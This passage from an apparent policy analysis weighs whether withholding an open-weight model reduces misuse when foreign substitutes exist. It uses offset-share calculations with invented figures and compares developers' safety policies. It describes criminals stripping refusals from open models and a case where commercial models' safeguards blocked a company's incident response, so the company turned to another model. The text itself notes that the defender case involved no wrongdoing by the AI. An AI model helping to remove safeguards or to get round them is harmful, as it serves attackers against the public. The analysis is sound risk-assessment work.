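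A government could pressure these companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes banning open models that fail a safety assessment, and argues that attackers would normally need Hugging Face or a large American cloud company to use such models. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who disagrees and expects a ban to stop legitimate American users while attackers abroad download the weights. Peng is probably right about a 16-gigabyte file that runs on a gaming computer. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for Kimi K3, because its users need scarce hardware and the companies that rent out that hardware can check who their customers are. MacCarthy accepts that servers outside American jurisdiction remain a problem, and suggests cooperating with China to deal with them.

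### Misuse by criminals and extremists

The software criminals build is the best evidence of which models they use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that run on unrestricted models and offer services such as sexual role-play, hacking help and malicious code. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. Garcia and colleagues classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications as explicitly malicious. One developer's hacking tools use a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral.

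Researchers can often establish a model's origin in these cases because the application's code or documentation names the model. They can learn from this evidence what a program can do, but not whether anyone has used it to commit a crime. Reports of attacks usually contain less technical detail. CrowdStrike found that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, but the evaluator would also need to know whether the hackers used DeepSeek's own service, another host or a private copy, and whether anyone had modified the model.

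The evidence on extremists is thinner. WYSU reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Nobody has identified the model or confirmed the claim. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools. That total doesn't separate American from Chinese models, or private copies from hosted services, so it can't be used to compare W with S.

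Recorded cases over-represent closed services because their providers can notice misuse, as Anthropic did with Claude. Investigators learn that someone has misused a private copy of a model only if the user talks about it, leaves traces in an attack or has a computer seized by the police. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people misuse closed services and 500 misuse private copies. If investigators detect 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, they will record ten cases on closed services and five on private copies. Misuse of closed services would then appear twice as common as misuse of private copies, when it is actually a tenth as common. An evaluator should therefore not treat a lack of recorded cases involving Kimi or GLM as evidence that attackers avoid them.

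### Whether withholding W would shrink the supply

If an American developer withholds W's weights, people who would have modified it could modify a foreign model, keep working on an older American one, or stop. The evidence suggests most would not stop. The share of new unrestricted uploads built on Chinese base models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. The accounts that compress and redistribute models treat Chinese and American ones the same way.

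Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent in February 2026, as Llama stagnated and Qwen improved. Yet uploads of unrestricted models and copies peaked at around 1,000 a month in early 2026. The automated tool accounts for some of the growth in uploads, so these figures don't show how many people moved from Llama to Qwen, but they make it unlikely that the supply of modified versions depends on any one American developer.

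The number of versions matters less than the capability of the best one that runs on the attacker's hardware. If attackers can already choose among hundreds of unrestricted models, removing a hundred would make no difference unless one of those removed was clearly better than the rest. An evaluator should therefore compare W with the best foreign model that runs on the same equipment, making separate comparisons for a gaming computer, a single 80-gigabyte chip and a rented server.

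gpt-oss-120b can run on a single chip. When OpenAI published it in August 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 were too large to do so. By February 2026 at the latest, Alibaba offered a Qwen model of about the same size as gpt-oss-120b, with 122 billion parameters. If that model is as useful for misuse, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have delayed attackers with one chip by six months at most.

Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, which makes it possible to test how people who modify models respond. An evaluator could track the accounts that modified earlier Qwen models and compare how their uploads changed after the decision with how uploads changed for accounts that mainly modified other model families. A move to GLM, DeepSeek or gpt-oss would be evidence that withholding one model changes which model people modify. If the accounts kept modifying older Qwen models or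 published much less, withholding would have slowed improvement in the supply of unrestricted models.

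## Combine the results and judge whether withholding reduced risk

To judge whether withholding W reduced risk, an evaluator has to combine the results on ability, refusals, cost and tampering to estimate how much harm attackers do while W is withheld and how much they would do if it were released.

### Why a single score hides the answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing W would lead to 200 successful frauds a year, costing victims $1,000 each, and ten successful attacks on hospitals, costing $1 million each. If the developer withholds W, attackers using S would still carry out 190 of the frauds but only four of the hospital attacks.

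Withholding W looks almost pointless if we count crimes, since 194 of the 210 (92 per cent) still happen. But it looks worthwhile if we count money, since only $4.19 million of the $10.2 million in losses (41 per cent) remains. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that withholding W prevents six attacks in ten, which a hospital would want to know.

The evaluator should therefore keep a separate profile for each kind of attacker and each domain. For someone denied Mythos Preview in autumn 2026, two profiles might look like this:

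| | Criminal group building exploits with a private copy of GLM-5.3 | Novice seeking laboratory help from a hosted Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with W | Close on single exploits | Largely unmeasured |
| Chance of being blocked | Very low | Moderate, and depends on the host |
| Cost | Rented servers and some skill | A subscription, or nothing |
| Chance of detection | Low unless the attack itself gives them away | Higher if the host monitors requests |
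| Possibility of recall | None | The host can withdraw the model, but other hosts may offer it |

Each row affects a different part of the calculation. Ability determines the uplift, and the chance of being blocked determines how many attempts get any help. Cost limits how many people try and how often. Detection removes some attackers, and recall determines how long the harm can continue after someone notices it.

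### A worked example

Take 1,000 attempts by one kind of attacker at one task, and count only the successes beyond those the attackers would achieve with ordinary tools. All the figures are invented. S gives 6 points of uplift and blocks 5 per cent of attempts. If the developer withholds W, everyone uses S:

1,000 × 0.95 × 0.06 = 57 extra successes

W gives 10 points of uplift. Suppose the developer releases it behind an interface that blocks 90 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and everyone blocked falls back on S. The 100 attempts that get through produce 10 successes, and the 900 blocked ones produce 900 × 0.95 × 0.06, or about 51, for a total of about 61.

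If the developer instead publishes W's weights and only 5 per cent of attempts are blocked, the 950 that get through produce 95 successes. The other 50 are retried with S and produce about 3 more, for a total of about 98.

The offset share is the part of the risk from releasing W that remains, through substitutes, when the developer withholds it:

offset share = successes with W withheld ÷ successes with W released

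For the open release the ratio is 57 ÷ 98, or 58 per cent, so withholding the weights prevents about 41 successes per 1,000 attempts. For the hosted release it is 57 ÷ 61, or 93 per cent, so withholding hosted access prevents only about four. A developer who cites a foreign substitute to justify publishing the weights may therefore have a good argument only for offering W through an interface.

Monitoring could make the hosted release safer than withholding W. Some of the 900 blocked attackers might lose their accounts, attract police attention and give up before they try S. If more than about 8 per cent of them did, the total would fall below 57. This puts numbers on Gomes's argument that restriction drives people away from supervised providers. Monitoring has this effect only if attackers try the supervised model first, which a careful criminal wouldn't do.

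### When the verdict changes

The result depends on several numbers that nobody knows precisely. Changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Change to the example | Successes with W withheld | Successes with W's weights published | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 98 | 58% |
| S gives 9 points of uplift | 86 | 99 | 86% |
| S gives 3 points of uplift | 29 | 96 | 30% |
| Only half the attackers would use S | 29 | 96 | 30% |
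| S blocks 50% of attempts | 30 | 97 | 31% |
| W's published weights block 60% | 57 | 74 | 77% |

If a trial estimated S's uplift at 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9, the offset share could be anywhere from 30 to 86 per cent. An equivalence test with a narrow margin would limit this uncertainty.

Suppose the developer decides in advance to withhold the weights if doing so prevents at least 20 successes per 1,000 attempts. In the original example it prevents 41, so the developer withholds them. The developer would no longer withhold them if S gave more than about 8.3 points of uplift. The decision would also change if W's published weights kept blocking 60 per cent of attempts, because withholding would then prevent only 17 successes. A developer who relied on this row would have to supply evidence that the model would keep refusing that often after its weights were published.

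In the fourth row, half the attackers don't switch to S because they never find it, can't run it or don't bother. This has the same effect as halving S's uplift. An evaluator who tests both models perfectly but assumes that everyone would switch could therefore get the offset share badly wrong. The evidence on switching is much weaker than the evidence on ability, so switching probably contributes more of the uncertainty.

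The offset share also does not measure how severe the harm is. A share of 58 per cent could mean that withholding W prevents 41 petty frauds or 41 releases of a pathogen. Reports that give the share should always also give the number of successes prevented and the harm from each.

### What a lead of a few months buys

Even if S will eventually match W, withholding W may reduce risk until then. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year at a steady rate, and withholding W's weights prevents 41 successes a year, a four-month lag would mean about 14 fewer successes, and a seven-month lag about 24.

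Some of these attacks may happen later anyway. A fraudster who waits four months for a substitute probably loses four months of income, but an intelligence service planning a single break-in can wait. The delay reduces the harm from a patient attacker only if defenders use it to fix whatever the attacker would have exploited.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives an idea of what defenders can find in that time. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI says its researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches,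 and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure discovery, which is only the first step. Somebody still has to check each patch, publish it and persuade people to install it. If defenders install fixes at a constant rate and take *T* months on average, the share of systems protected after a lead of *L* months is 1 − e^(−*L*/*T*):

| Average time to install a fix | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
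|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | Over 99% |
| 3 months | 74% | 90% |
| 24 months | 15% | 25% |

A browser that updates itself might belong in the table's first row, and water plant equipment in the last. The table assumes that defenders learn of every flaw on the first day. If selected companies get W two months after it is ready, a four-month lead shrinks to two months.

Publishing a fix can also expose people who are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, built its Chrome exploit from public information about known flaws. A short lead that produces hundreds of patches might therefore protect the users in the first row but leave those in the last row worse off.

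A lead over foreign substitutes doesn't reduce risk if attackers already have an adequate tool for the task, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seems to be for confirming suspected flaws in web applications. It also doesn't protect against an attacker willing to wait for a substitute if defenders can't use the time. Anthropic expects defence against a pandemic virus to take several years even in the best case, so a seven-month lead would cover only a small part of the work, though fewer people could attempt an attack during those months.

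Mythos Preview is one case where the lead from withholding a model can be measured. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026, and at the end of August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at building single exploits. The lead on that task was therefore between four and five months. Its value depends on how many of the flaws Mythos found had been fixed on users' machines by the end of August, and Anthropic and its partners are best placed to publish that figure.

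### How small steps add up to a large risk

Developers who measure W only against the best current substitute could approve every model in a long series without noticing, or deciding to accept, the total increase in risk. Suppose 10 per cent of attackers succeed with the tools of 2021, each new open release adds 2 percentage points, and developers treat any increase under 3 points as unimportant. Every release would pass, and after eight of them 26 per cent of attackers would succeed.

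In OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels of risk "even without any clear step change improvements", so they advised developers to consider absolute risk too. They expected that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at the same pace.

One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards, does this for biology by measuring how much more a model helps novices than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the limit were 15 points above the 2021 baseline, the eighth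 release in the example would fail because it brings the total to 16.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to test each year. Participants in a new trial have learned from recent AI models, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers, so nobody can fully recreate the conditions of 2021. Results from old control groups would help if the tasks and participants were similar.

The more serious objection is that a limit on one developer does not bind the others. If a company withholds the eighth model and a rival publishes an equivalent one a month later, the total still reaches 16 points. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous. Anthropic adds in its policy that if a careful developer pauses alone, developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful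 one loses its ability to do safety research.

This objection shows a limit on what a single company can achieve, but the total risk remains just as high. The evaluator needs both measurements. One developer can use the difference between W and S to see what its own restraint would accomplish, while a government, or several developers acting together, can use the distance from a fixed baseline to judge whether everyone should stop.

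A release can also affect what rivals do next. DeepSeek's release policy gives more of its models the lightest review when an American company publishes a stronger open model. OpenAI treated new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba as support for publishing gpt-oss. If each developer takes the others' models as given, each release helps to justify the next. An estimate of the harm from releasing W should therefore include the harm from any later releases it makes easier to approve, though this effect is hard to measure.

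### What defenders lose

So far the calculation has counted only attackers, but withholding W also deprives defenders, who could use it against every attack, including those that need no AI. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed with ordinary tools. Successful attacks then total 157 with W withheld, 161 with the hosted release and 198 with the open one. For release to break even, W would have to help defenders stop about 3 per cent of otherwise successful attacks in the hosted case and 21 per cent in the open case, beyond what they could stop with S.

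Three per cent seems achievable for software flaws, but twenty-one per cent would require many ordinary organisations to adopt W quickly, and they are often slow even to install patches. Giving W only to selected defenders avoids the extra attacks, but it helps only the targets they protect.

The usual example of restrictions hurting defenders is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports part of what others have said about the attack. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and it used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. After commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests, it used GLM-5.2. The work took hours instead of days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company.

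Some later accounts claim more than this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as respond to it. Hugging Face credits the detection to language models that it doesn't name, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. Just Security refers to the "superiority" of open-weight systems for defence, but the requests to commercial models were blocked, so the two were never compared. The days saved are measured against the usual time for such work, so they can't show how much the blocked requests delayed the response.

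The company also didn't know who had attacked it when it published its account on 16 July. It noted that no usage policy bound the attacker, who might have used an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not that criminals had a better tool than their victims.

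Hugging Face says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. Providers could also approve incident responders in advance. Anthropic's policy already exempts trusted users from some classifiers, though they would still have to send the attacker's data to an outside company.

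The offset share applies to defenders too. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, so withholding a better model would have hurt the company less than if no substitute had existed. But defenders can't always use the substitute that attackers use. Just Security reports that US officials are considering a ban on Chinese models in government systems, among other measures. Under such a ban, a US agency could lose access to both W and S, while an attacker would lose only W.

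### Rules that let developers respond to rivals

Developers' own policies already include versions of the substitution claim, but they allow a rival's release to change different things:

| Policy | What a rival's release can change | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires | It must not meaningfully increase overall risk, must announce the change and must stay more protective than the rival |
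| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic commits to stricter, industry-wide standards | It keeps its own plans whatever rivals do |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Whether DeepSeek can publish weights after its usual assessment | Stricter conditions apply near the closed frontier |

OpenAI's rule applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also share information to support its claim that its own safeguards remain stronger, a condition it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

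That condition is weak when the rival is an open-weight model that blocks almost nothing. In the worked example, W's developer could cut its blocking rate from 90 to 50 per cent and still be far more protective than S, but successes would rise from about 61 to about 79 per 1,000 attempts. Only the first condition, on overall risk, could prevent this, and the framework doesn't specify how large an increase counts as meaningful. The framework also measures a model's biological ability against the tools available in 2021, but it allows OpenAI to set the model's safeguards partly by what rivals have released since. A model could therefore still count as dangerous under the fixed baseline while its safeguards become weaker.

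The rule may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to rate Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. No replacement text appears to be public yet.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic can't promise to take the industry-wide steps on its own, but it commits to taking them when it is confident that other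 relevant developers are doing the same.

The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise to pause was less binding than it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Even so, a company that has promised to pause has to explain itself publicly when it breaks the promise, and the new policy removes that pressure. One advantage of the new policy over OpenAI's rule is that a reckless rival gives Anthropic no automatic reason to weaken existing protections. For chemical and biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current safeguards.

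The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, uses the term "similarly safe or safer models". This implies a different comparison from the one developers usually make, which is between models' capabilities. If a developer shows that W is no more capable than a rival's model, it has shown only that the two may be similarly dangerous. To show that they are similarly safe, it would also have to compare their safeguards, the forms of access and how easily users can modify them. Matching GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench would therefore be a poor reason to call a new open-weight model safe.

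### Testing every capable model

If withholding a model achieves little because other developers release similar ones, the obvious response is to test all capable models by the same standard. Anthropic supports mandatory testing of open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Just Security proposes much the same, with continued testing after release.

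In the worked example, withholding W's weights prevents 41 of the 98 successes. A common rule that also stopped S would prevent the other 57 if attackers had no other model to use, but in practice they would fall back on the next-best one. A rule adopted now could not recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so the benefit would come from limiting the next generation of models.

Testers can treat all models alike while testing them differently according to how they are released. They should test a closed model with its safeguards on and estimate how often attackers get past them. They should test an open-weight model after removing its refusals and training it for harm. If the limit were 70 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, S would pass at 57 and the hosted version of W at 61, but W's weights would fail at 98. The rule would therefore permit hosted access to W and forbid the release of its weights, regardless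 of the developer's country.

MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, including American ones. He rejects the argument that testing them is pointless because users can strip their safeguards. He notes that fine-tuning and distillation can remove safeguards from closed models too. But the host of a closed model can notice suspicious fine-tuning and end access. A better reason to test open-weight models is that testing one without its safeguards would still show how much harm it could do.

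Just Security's candidates to run the tests include an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and a network of private auditors under CAISI. It suggests that a neutral international agency might be best in the end. CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show that outsiders can examine Chinese models without the developers' help once the weights are public. A test meant to stop a dangerous release has to happen before then, so it needs the developer's cooperation or an order from its government. Withdrawing a model that later fails, as Just Security proposes, would not affect copies already downloaded.

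Effective testing therefore depends on China. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons is possible because they endanger China too. MacCarthy argues that the US would have more leverage if every model had to pass American tests to enter the American market. Just Security thinks China might object to an American agency testing its models, but notes that China already screens all public AI models, including foreign ones, before release. That screening concerns political content, so it is more a precedent for prior approval than a test for misuse.

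The Chinese government may have its own reasons to add such a test. Its draft export rules would require licences for some of the most capable models, and officials reviewing a licence could also ask for results on hacking and biology. The two governments could begin by agreeing on one fixed baseline and one limit for the most serious biological risks, and by exchanging results for models whose weights are already public, so each side can check the other's results. They wouldn't have to share their methods or trust each other's laboratories at first.
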